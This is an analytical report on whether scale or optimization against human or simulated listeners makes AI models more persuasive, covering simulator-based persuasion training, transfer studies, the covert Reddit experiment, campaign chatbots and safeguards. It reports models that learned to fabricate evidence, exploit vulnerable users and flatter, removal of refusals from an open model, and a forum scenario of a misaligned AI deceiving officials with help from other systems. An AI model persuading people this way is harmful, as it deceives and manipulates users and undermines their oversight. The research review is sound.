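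The two experiments also differ in how many true facts the persuader could use. A model that argues about a familiar policy can usually find plenty for either side, so it gains little by inventing more. An Old Bailey prosecutor with a weak case soon runs out. A persuader should therefore gain most from fabrication when few facts support its case and the listener can't check, as with a worthless product or a baseless rumour. In the Levers experiments, where neither problem was severe, selecting replies for opinion change lowered the open models' accuracy by only about two points.

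### Whether scale has the same effect

Optimizing a model against listeners' reactions can change how it persuades as well as how strongly. With simulated listeners, it turned models that were mostly honest or safe into ones that routinely lied or exploited weakness. The effects seen with real people were milder. OpenAI released an agreeable chatbot and withdrew it within days, and accuracy fell slightly in the Levers experiments. How far a real system would go depends on what its operator rewards and penalizes. None of these studies trained a model over many rounds on real people's changes of belief.

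Pre-training on more text has no comparable effect, because it doesn't reward a model for how listeners react. In the Levers experiments, larger models given the same basic chat training were more accurate as well as more persuasive. A larger model can still learn flattery from the text it imitates, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know how much sycophancy comes from that text and how much from later training.

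Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict accuracy. In one experiment, fact-checking rated more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims as inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older and smaller GPT-3.5. Developers' post-training differed too much between the models to attribute this gap to scale, but the gap does show that later stages of development can undo the accuracy a model gains from scale.

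Training larger models this way seems to produce the same problem. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters learned to exploit its simulated users, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 followed the same pattern as the smaller prosecutors. Both are small by current standards. A far more capable model might make better honest arguments and have less need to lie, or it might find tricks that smaller models don't. Williams and colleagues expect better optimization methods to make manipulation more effective, since methods that find high-reward replies more effectively will also find the dishonest ones more effectively.

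## Can simulated people replace live ones?

The chatbot that learned to single out vulnerable users and the prosecutor that learned to invent evidence both practised on language models playing people. These models answer at once and cost very little, so an operator can run as many conversations as it likes. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), which trained a sales agent on simulated customers, argues that practising on real customers is risky and that they provide little feedback.

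An operator can also return a simulated listener to the same point in a conversation and try several replies on it. A real person who has heard one reply can't react to the next as if they hadn't, which is a large part of why live comparisons need so many people. If simulated listeners reacted as people do, optimizing a persuader would take only computing power, just as scaling a model does.

### How a persuader practises on a simulated listener

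The training cycle usually works like this:

1. The developer gives one language model, the persuader, a claim to argue for, and gives another, the listener, a character or an initial opinion.
2. The persuader writes a message and the listener replies.
3. A program asks the listener how far it agrees with the claim.
4. The change in its answer becomes the persuader's reward.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the persuader, and the cycle starts again.

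The listener model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the cycle adds no new information about people. The persuader can learn only what the listener already captures about human reactions, along with the listener's errors.

Cheng and You based their version on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender influences a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose a buyer thinks a used car has a 30% chance of being sound, and will buy it if that chance rises to at least 50%. The seller commits to an inspection that passes every sound car and three in seven faulty ones. As a result, 60% of cars pass, and half of those are sound. The buyer knows how the inspection works and still buys every car that passes, which is twice as many as with a perfect inspection.

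In the experiment itself, the persuader tried to move an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,700 examples from online debates and similar sources. They then compared it with models that had no such training, over three rounds of conversation:

| Persuader | Average shift (points on a 1–7 scale) |
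|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after training | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 |

Training raised the small model's effect by about 80%, but DeepSeek-R1 was still more than three times as persuasive. This favours large models over small trained ones, but it is weaker evidence for scale itself. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was barely more persuasive than the 8-billion-parameter one, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude also differ from the Llama models in their post-training.

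The size of the gap also depended on which model played the listener. The trained 3B model shifted Mistral 7B by 1.67 points, and DeepSeek-R1 shifted it by 1.81. Even the untrained 3B model shifted Mistral 7B by 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 shifted the Llama listener.

### Rewarding every turn

In October 2026, Liu, Shen and colleagues reported in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* that a small trained model outperformed the alternatives tested. They had trained the model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with a method they call PROBE-RPO. In one scenario, a hospital executive has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a sepsis protocol he helped to pioneer. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played each listener, with a hidden reason to resist, such as a threat to the character's identity or a dislike of pressure. The listener could accept, accept on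 one condition, reject, or end the conversation without deciding.

A reward that comes only at the end doesn't show which message helped. PROBE-RPO therefore measures the listener's belief after every turn:

1. The program copies the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions in the copy: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it now feels more open to the proposal.
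2. For each question, the program takes the probability that the model would answer yes and subtracts the probability that it would answer no. The average of the three results is the belief score B, which runs from −1 to 1.
3. The reward for turn t is half the change in that score, (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁)/2.
4. The program discards the copy, so the questions don't affect the conversation.

Over a conversation, these rewards add up to half the total change in B, so the persuader gains nothing by prolonging it. The persuader gets a separate reward for the final decision, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection. A judge model's rating of the strategy can raise or lower this separate reward by up to two points.

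In one test conversation, a laboratory manager asked a senior scientist to replicate a result before publishing it. The first two messages hardly changed the belief score. The third proposed a 30-day plan with no forms or committees and received a reward of 0.72 out of 1. The scientist accepted two turns later.

On 120 new scenarios, the conversations ended as follows:

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
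|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded only for the decision | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with PROBE-RPO | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 25.0% | 35.8% | 33.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |

The same Qwen3-14B model that the persuader had practised on also played the listener and judged whether the persuader had succeeded. No person took part. The commercial models received the same instructions but had no practice. Claude Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller, cheaper models, so the comparison wasn't with the largest models available.

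The trained model learned something that also worked on other listeners. On 60 of the scenarios, it won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna persuaded a copy of itself 38% of the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the listener, the trained model reached 45% and GPT-5.6 Luna 28%.

But much of its advantage lay in getting a final yes. If conditional acceptances also count, its lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main test falls from 27 points to 12. On that count, it also ties with GPT-5.6 Luna at 76.7% when Claude Haiku 4.5 is the listener. Closing a deal is a real skill, but unlike people, these listeners had written rules for when to commit.

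The turn-by-turn reward may also explain part of the difference from Cheng and You's result, since they rewarded only the final opinion. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only the decision, their 4B model merely matched the commercial models.

The best version of the model needed only about 3,840 practice conversations, which would cost about $13,000 with real people at the earlier rate of $3.33 each. The simulator saved money, but its larger advantage was that the researchers could run each scenario four times from the same starting point and measure the simulated listener's reaction after every turn with very little noise.

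### Do the gains carry over to people?

No published study seems to have trained a persuader on simulated listeners and then measured, in a reasonably large sample, how much more it changed real people's beliefs. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) tested its donation-seeking agents on both real people and donors played by GPT-3.5, but only 15 people took part, with 45 conversations per agent. By the sample-size formula given earlier, 45 conversations per agent are enough to detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than most persuasion gains.

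Other studies asked people to check the simulated listener instead. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations, and the reviewers generally found the listener's changes of opinion reasonable. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter persuaders and had experts read 100 of the conversations. The experts' guesses about the listener's final opinion matched its own report 78% of the time. These checks show that the simulated reactions make sense to a reader, which is a much easier test than predicting how that reader would have reacted.

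The closest thing to a proper transfer test involves helpful assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant on different simulated users. One simulator was an ordinary language model prompted to act like a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what real users had written to chatbots. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

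Practice with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But real people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time (interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%). A large gain in simulation can therefore bring no benefit to real users, although training on a simulator fitted to human data can produce a moderate benefit. These assistants were rewarded for the quality of their help, so persuasion might transfer better or worse.

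Research on predicting experimental results looks more promising, though accuracy varies. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a test by Hewitt and others in which GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the average effects in American survey experiments. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, but low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms.

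In the selection formula, a correlation of 0.85 would capture 85% of the gain from a perfect ranking. But large and small effects are fairly easy to tell apart in a set of unrelated experiments. A persuader's drafts all argue for the same thing, and their effects may differ by only a point or two. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on Upworthy's headlines, where the options were similarly close. Hoq and Weninger (2026) found in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* that models often got the direction of an effect right but not its size, and choosing the better of two good drafts depends on size.

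### A model of human persuadability

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of data that a better simulator needs. GPT-5 tried to persuade 255 American adults in separate conversations, and most of them rated their agreement with a statement before, during and after the exchange. The researchers grouped 84 participants by the pattern of their ratings. The ratings of 44 hardly moved, while those of the other 40 moved a lot early on and then drifted partly back.

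Their simulated listener keeps an explicit record of its beliefs. The researchers built a network for each of 27 statements, linking the statement to three or four supporting beliefs. A language model splits each message into separate claims, and each claim raises or lowers the probability of particular beliefs. The size of the change depends on how relevant the claim is and whether the listener responds more to logic, emotion or authority. The network then updates the listener's overall opinion, and a language model writes the listener's reply.

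The judge was again a language model, GPT-5.4, which rated how human the resulting conversations looked. Conversations with the network listener scored 81.3 out of 100, those with real people 80.0, and those with an ordinary language model playing the listener 64.7.

A stricter test compared the simulators with 76 people on a single statement. Each simulator started from a person's initial beliefs and had to predict that person's later ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the ordinary language model. Predicting from other people with similar initial beliefs gave an error of 0.151. Moore and colleagues treat these small differences as a pilot result.

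A simulator that is off by 14 points in 100 for one person may still be useful, because a persuader only needs it to rank messages correctly on average. But another of their tests shows how badly the ordinary language model can rank them. A "naive" persuader gave no arguments and just repeated that the statement was true or false. The ordinary model's belief moved about 8 points more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments, while the network listener's moved 7 points less. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition raised the ordinary model's belief from 3% to 92%, after GPT-5's arguments had left it at 3%.

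Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, and the naive one came second when the listener was the ordinary model and last when it was the network. They didn't test bare repetition on people, so the network's resistance to it is a plausible but untested assumption. They also left open whether a persuader trained on such a simulator would work on people.

### What a simulated listener gets wrong

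One danger is that a persuader learns to exploit the simulator's quirks. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, the prosecutor that learned to fabricate was trained against a juror instructed to believe all the evidence. Language models also have less obvious quirks. Moore and colleagues had a persuader argue for a statement in one conversation and against it in a matching one. On average, the ordinary simulated listener moved about 15 points out of 100 further in one conversation than in the other, twice the gap for the network listener.

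*ToMAP* reports a clear case of a quirk that didn't transfer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen persuader's effect on the Qwen listener it trained with from 8.4 to 14.7 percentage points. On Phi-4, which it hadn't trained with, the effect fell from 21.5 to 16.2 points. The same training did transfer for a small Llama persuader, raising its effect on Phi-4 from 19.2 to 28.6 points. Testing on several simulated listeners can expose some of these failures, but not a quirk that all the listeners share.

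A simulator can also miss what real people ignore or resent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that when GPT-4o played a customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for real people. A persuader that practises on such patient customers gets little experience of people who reply "no thanks" and leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) warns that a simulator that doesn't resist sales pressure will reward tactics that real customers ignore or punish.

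Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing resistance into their listeners' instructions, so that pressure and repetition would backfire. These rules draw on psychological theory, but the researchers chose the exact thresholds themselves. The three belief questions also didn't cover whether the listener felt pressured.

Even in the simulation, the tactics that most raised listeners' belief scores differed from those that best won their acceptance. Spelling out the practical details worked best for winning acceptance but worst for raising the score, which rose most with open questions about the listener's concerns. Doubling the weight on the belief reward cut the best acceptance rate from 52.5% to 30.0%, although listeners' final belief scores were just as high.

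### Combining scale, simulation and live responses

Suh and colleagues found that using a larger model to simulate people helped only when the model was fine-tuned on human data. They trained assistants on different simulators and compared each with the untrained assistant on a benchmark of real users' requests. As the fine-tuned simulator grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, its assistant's win rate rose from 68% to 75%. Larger role-playing simulators produced no significant improvement, perhaps because a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user.

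Human data can also make up for a smaller model. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions for new studies were 26% closer to the real spread of answers than the original model's, and it outperformed GPT-4o by 13%. For sales, *TRACER* (2026) fits a simulated customer to real conversations, including those where the customer dropped out.

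An operator could therefore use a simulator to screen drafts and test only the most promising ones on live people. In the earlier example, testing ten random messages on 900 people each gained about 1.1pp over an average message, when the messages' true effects had a spread of 1pp. If a simulator first scored 1,000 drafts, and its scores correlated at 0.3 with their real effects, its top ten would average 0.8pp above the average draft. The same live test would then add about 1.0pp, for a total gain of 1.8pp with no extra participants.

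If the correlation were zero, the total would return to 1.1pp. If it were −0.3, because the simulator gave high scores to drafts that use pressure people resent, the total would fall to about 0.2pp. An operator can guard against this by including some randomly chosen drafts in the live test and checking whether the simulator's highest-scoring drafts do better.

The operator can then retrain the simulator on the live results for the next round. Suh and colleagues note that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes, and Meta's chatbot team had already seen a reward model become useless on live chats within a month. Simulation can reduce the number of live responses needed in each round, but the operator has to keep collecting them.

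## Who could optimize against live responses, and would it work outside experiments?

To keep improving a persuader, an operator needs a steady supply of people who respond to it and a way to measure the intended outcome. Organizations vary widely in their access to both.

| Actor | Main advantage | What it can measure quickly | What it measures slowly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A large model and many regular users | Ratings and continued use, at once; opinions, within minutes if it surveys users | Lasting beliefs, after weeks or months |
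| Advertising platform | A huge audience and control over who sees each ad | Clicks, at once; purchases, within days or weeks | Beliefs and votes |
| Campaign or state | A large budget | Replies, within hours; survey answers, within days | Votes |
| Small group | An open model it can alter freely | Paid participants' opinions, within minutes | Anything that takes a large sample |

### Developers and advertising platforms

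Model developers are in the best position to combine scale with feedback. They can randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot and compare the results within a week, as Meta did for its character chatbots. If an assistant also shops for its users, much less time passes between a message and a sale than usual, and the developer can see the purchase as soon as it happens.

Companies' public statements don't rule out this kind of learning. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads people see. Since August 2025, Anthropic has asked consumer users whether it may train on their chats. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said they would not influence answers. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, but that promise doesn't stop OpenAI from learning from them itself.

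An advertising platform can show a message to people who never asked for it, whereas a chatbot has to wait for users to start a conversation. The platform's weakness is that it measures clicks and purchases rather than beliefs.

In their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways powerful organizations could gain. The richest could get the best persuaders, and even if everyone had equal access, the suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. That is more likely if a good general-purpose model is enough, because a charity can rent the model but not the reactions of millions of users.

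### Campaigns, states and small groups

Some American campaigns already hold the kind of conversations that optimizing against live responses would require. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections, using material the campaign has approved. They can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one although he is "pretty against AI".

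However, few voters reply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters responded to the chatbot. At that rate, a campaign would have to send about 410,000 texts to get 3,500 people to talk to each of two versions, which is enough to detect a 1pp difference in opinion. An average US House district has about 760,000 people, including children. A campaign willing to pick the wrong version one time in five would need only about 38,000 texts, but everyone who replied would also have to give an opinion before and after the chat.

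Replies are much easier to optimize than votes. Detecting a 20% improvement in a 1.7% reply rate takes about 23,000 voters per version, and results come in within hours. A company that runs chatbots for many campaigns could pool their results, as LinkedIn does with job ads. It would probably learn how to get voters to reply long before it learned how to change their votes.

States have larger budgets, but they can't easily survey the targets of a secret campaign abroad. They mostly see likes, shares and replies, and often very few of those. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations have had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, and those replies provide no human reactions to learn from. But these are only the operations OpenAI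 caught, and a more successful one might also be better at hiding.

A small group can pay for feedback. At the earlier rate of $3.33 per conversation, it costs about $2,100 to have an 80% chance of picking the better of two versions that differ by 1pp. A budget of $50,000 would cover 23 such rounds. The group's main problem would be finding a new version that is 1pp better each time, since it lacks a large set of past reactions for training a reward model.

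### The covert Reddit experiment

A group can also find free human reactions on public forums. On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit any comment that changes their mind. For *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these debates. The researchers' accounts used GPT-4o and ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds, according to Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), an article from the research organization Forethought.

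The people in these debates didn't know they were arguing with a machine or taking part in an experiment, so they could not consent. The accounts also invented personal histories. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers stopped after a public backlash in 2025, and Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses how those comments used identity and authority.

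The experiment is some evidence that AI can persuade people outside a paid survey, but the setting was unusually favourable. Everyone who posted had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention. The accounts also used invented identities, which makes it hard to tell how much of their success came from good arguments and how much from lies about who was speaking.

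In an earlier OpenAI test on similar material, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the gap as a sign that ordinary tests understate what models can do, and argues that the deception made the Reddit test more realistic, because malicious operators will lie too. But the two percentiles measure different things, since the contractors judged how good an argument seemed, while Reddit users reported whether it had changed their minds.

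An operator that ignores consent can collect feedback that a university researcher can't, so published experiments may understate what optimizing against live responses could achieve.

### Why laboratory effects may not show up in elections

Tadepalli accepts that AI out-persuades experts in laboratory conversations but finds no sign of a comparable effect on elections or social media. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans spent about 90% of it. The polls still underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the ads had changed many minds, Republicans might have done better than their polls.

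The election result is weak evidence about AI persuasion. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, and using AI to make an ordinary ad more cheaply is very different from having a nine-minute conversation. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations assumed that a good ad moves vote choice by only about 0.015pp in the field. An ad ten times as effective would still have too small an effect to detect given a polling error of four points. The result makes it unlikely that the AI was an overwhelming persuader, but it could still have been a moderately useful one.

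The low reply rate is more informative because it limits the chatbot's average effect. Even if the chatbot moved everyone who replied by 10.6pp, the average effect of May 2025's frontier models on policy opinions, the average effect across all the voters the campaign texted would be only 0.18pp. The effect on votes would probably be even lower.

虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a *Science* news feature, reports that an even smaller share of people, only 73 of 8,000 (0.9%), were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Participants in paid experiments, by contrast, have already agreed to listen.

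Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, also calls persuasiveness the easy part and getting someone's attention the hard part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Writing the messages costs almost nothing, but the total cost falls by only a quarter to a half, presumably because campaigns still have to pay to reach voters.

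*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* generalizes the argument. The most widely seen posts and videos often reach tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical ones, but persuasiveness rarely varies that much. A message of average persuasiveness with a huge audience therefore usually changes more minds than a highly persuasive one with an ordinary audience.

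AI can also do worse than people once it has someone's attention. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, using a randomized experiment and a comparison of borrowers on either side of a cut-off. AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers. A year later, borrowers whose first calls came from AI had repaid 1% less of the late amount, even when humans had taken over after six days. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to an AI may feel less binding. The AI callers used older models than today's, but the result suggests that an advantage in text debates may not carry over to every kind of persuasion.

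Linch places current AI systems somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships, holding public attention and inventing new ideologies, which laboratory conversations don't test. Linch is moderately uncertain, but gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments. The ranking is a judgement about general influence, so it doesn't contradict AI beating champion debaters or its measured lead in conversations about policy.

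### Persuasion through everyday contact

An AI may not need to win attention for a political argument if people already consult it all day. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the usual picture of a salesman making a pitch is misleading. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Officials and the public rely on AI for more and more of their work because it is usually right.
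2. Checking everything it tells them would slow them down, so people who trust it get ahead of people who don't.
3. A false claim arrives among many useful ones, and nothing marks it as suspicious.
4. The same AI has also shaped staff memos, reports and social media posts, so the claim seems to have independent support.
5. When someone looks for evidence against the claim, the AI chooses what they see.

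In the post's main example, an AI convinces a busy politician that a loyal adviser is secretly working against them. The post doesn't suggest that AI could convince people of anything at all, such as that 1 + 1 = 3. It assumes the worst case, in which the AI is trying to deceive, different systems may cooperate, and there are no safeguards. It proposes having competing AI systems check one another as one safeguard, although users might not know which to believe.

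The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026) tested a mild version of this idea by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot instructed to argue against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used the same chatbot without this instruction. The third also used the chatbot without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

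| Condition | Change in attitude | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

One open conversation was therefore more than ten times as effective as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. If the three groups were equal in size, the standard error of the hidden persuasion estimate would be roughly 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations, depending on how well people's earlier attitudes predicted their later ones. So the true effect of hidden persuasion could be zero or a few times the estimate, but it would still be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

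This is strong evidence against large effects from occasional hidden arguments, but weaker evidence against the forum post's scenario. People already had a view on the policy, whereas the politician in that scenario has no independent way to check what the adviser is doing. The chatbot could also use its hidden arguments only when one subject came up, and users had only eight weeks to come to trust it.

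Small effects can also matter on a large platform. If 100 million voters used the same chatbot and it moved 1% of them, it would move a million people. A developer could try to increase the effect. By the earlier sample-size formula, distinguishing the chatbot in this experiment from one with twice the effect would take 3,400 to 14,000 users per version, which a popular service could easily supply. But each round would last eight weeks, so the developer could complete only about six a year.

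### What limited reach means for scale and feedback

When few people listen, making each conversation more persuasive adds little to the total effect. In the texting example, at the Levers slope, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise the effect on people who replied from 10.6pp to 13.8pp, but the average effect across all voters only from 0.18pp to 0.23pp.

A loop that optimized the opening text for replies could do more. If it raised replies by 45%, as much as Meta's email test raised opens, the average effect would reach 0.26pp. Matching that through scale alone would take about a thousand times the compute (about 170 to nearly 30,000 times, given the uncertainty in the slope). Doubling the number of voters on the list would do even more, without any improvement in the AI.

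There is good evidence that optimizing against live responses can increase attention. Besides the email test, Chai's best reward model raised 30-day retention by 30%, and most of Meta's chatbot releases increased use. But everyone in those experiments was already on a mailing list or using an app, and none of the experiments measured whether the extra attention changed beliefs. The 45% gain in the example is therefore an optimistic assumption, and the extra people who reply may only be curious.

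Scale could also increase reach in a way persuasion experiments don't measure. People consult a more capable assistant more often and for more important decisions, which is what the everyday-contact argument requires. A larger model might become more influential because people depend on it, even if its arguments were no more convincing than a smaller model's.

### What safeguards track

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold measures scale but gives little indication of whether a model was optimized with human feedback. Training Llama 3.1 8B took roughly a fourteenth of that compute, yet with the Levers reward model it was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The threshold might still have covered part of that system, because the reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o. A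 small group that managed to train a small reward model could stay far below the threshold.

Some developers test for manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, in September 2025. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that had a hidden goal. Researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards that favoured one side.

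The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or committed real money. The model could manipulate when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. But using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make it more successful, and results differed between subjects and countries. A developer that counted only manipulative tactics could therefore miss an effective persuader, and a test in one country might not predict what happens in another.

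DeepMind's study tested a fixed version of Gemini. It did not retrain the model on participants' reactions and test it again, so its results don't show what repeated retraining might produce. If a developer updates its chatbot every few weeks, a test done before the first release could soon be out of date.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a dangerous capability requires extra safeguards. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, one known result of training on user reactions. Those tests do not address the use of such reactions to change beliefs.

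EU law also bans some manipulative AI, whatever method produced it. Article 5 of the AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues summarize it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The ban could apply to a chatbot that learned to encourage its most vulnerable users to take drugs. It applies less clearly to a system that shifts millions of people's opinions by a point each, because no single person is harmed much. Akbulut and colleagues note that small individual harms can add up to a large social one, and they count harms below the legal standard in their tests.

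Other safeguards apply to the conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, which found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded when a notice before the chat disclosed the chatbot's intent. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive.

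These measures depend on the operator's cooperation. A developer can build an accuracy rule into its own chatbot, but a group with an open model can delete that rule or train away the model's refusals, as Dalmiere and colleagues did. Listeners are unlikely to notice the false claims that the rule is meant to prevent. In the expert comparison, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied to them.

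None of these rules and tests is specific to systems optimized against live human responses. The AI Act's threshold depends on compute, its ban depends on technique and harm, and DeepMind's tests depend on what a finished model does. To track this optimization, a regulator or outside assessor would need to know which human reactions the operator rewards and to repeat the persuasion tests as the system learned from those reactions.
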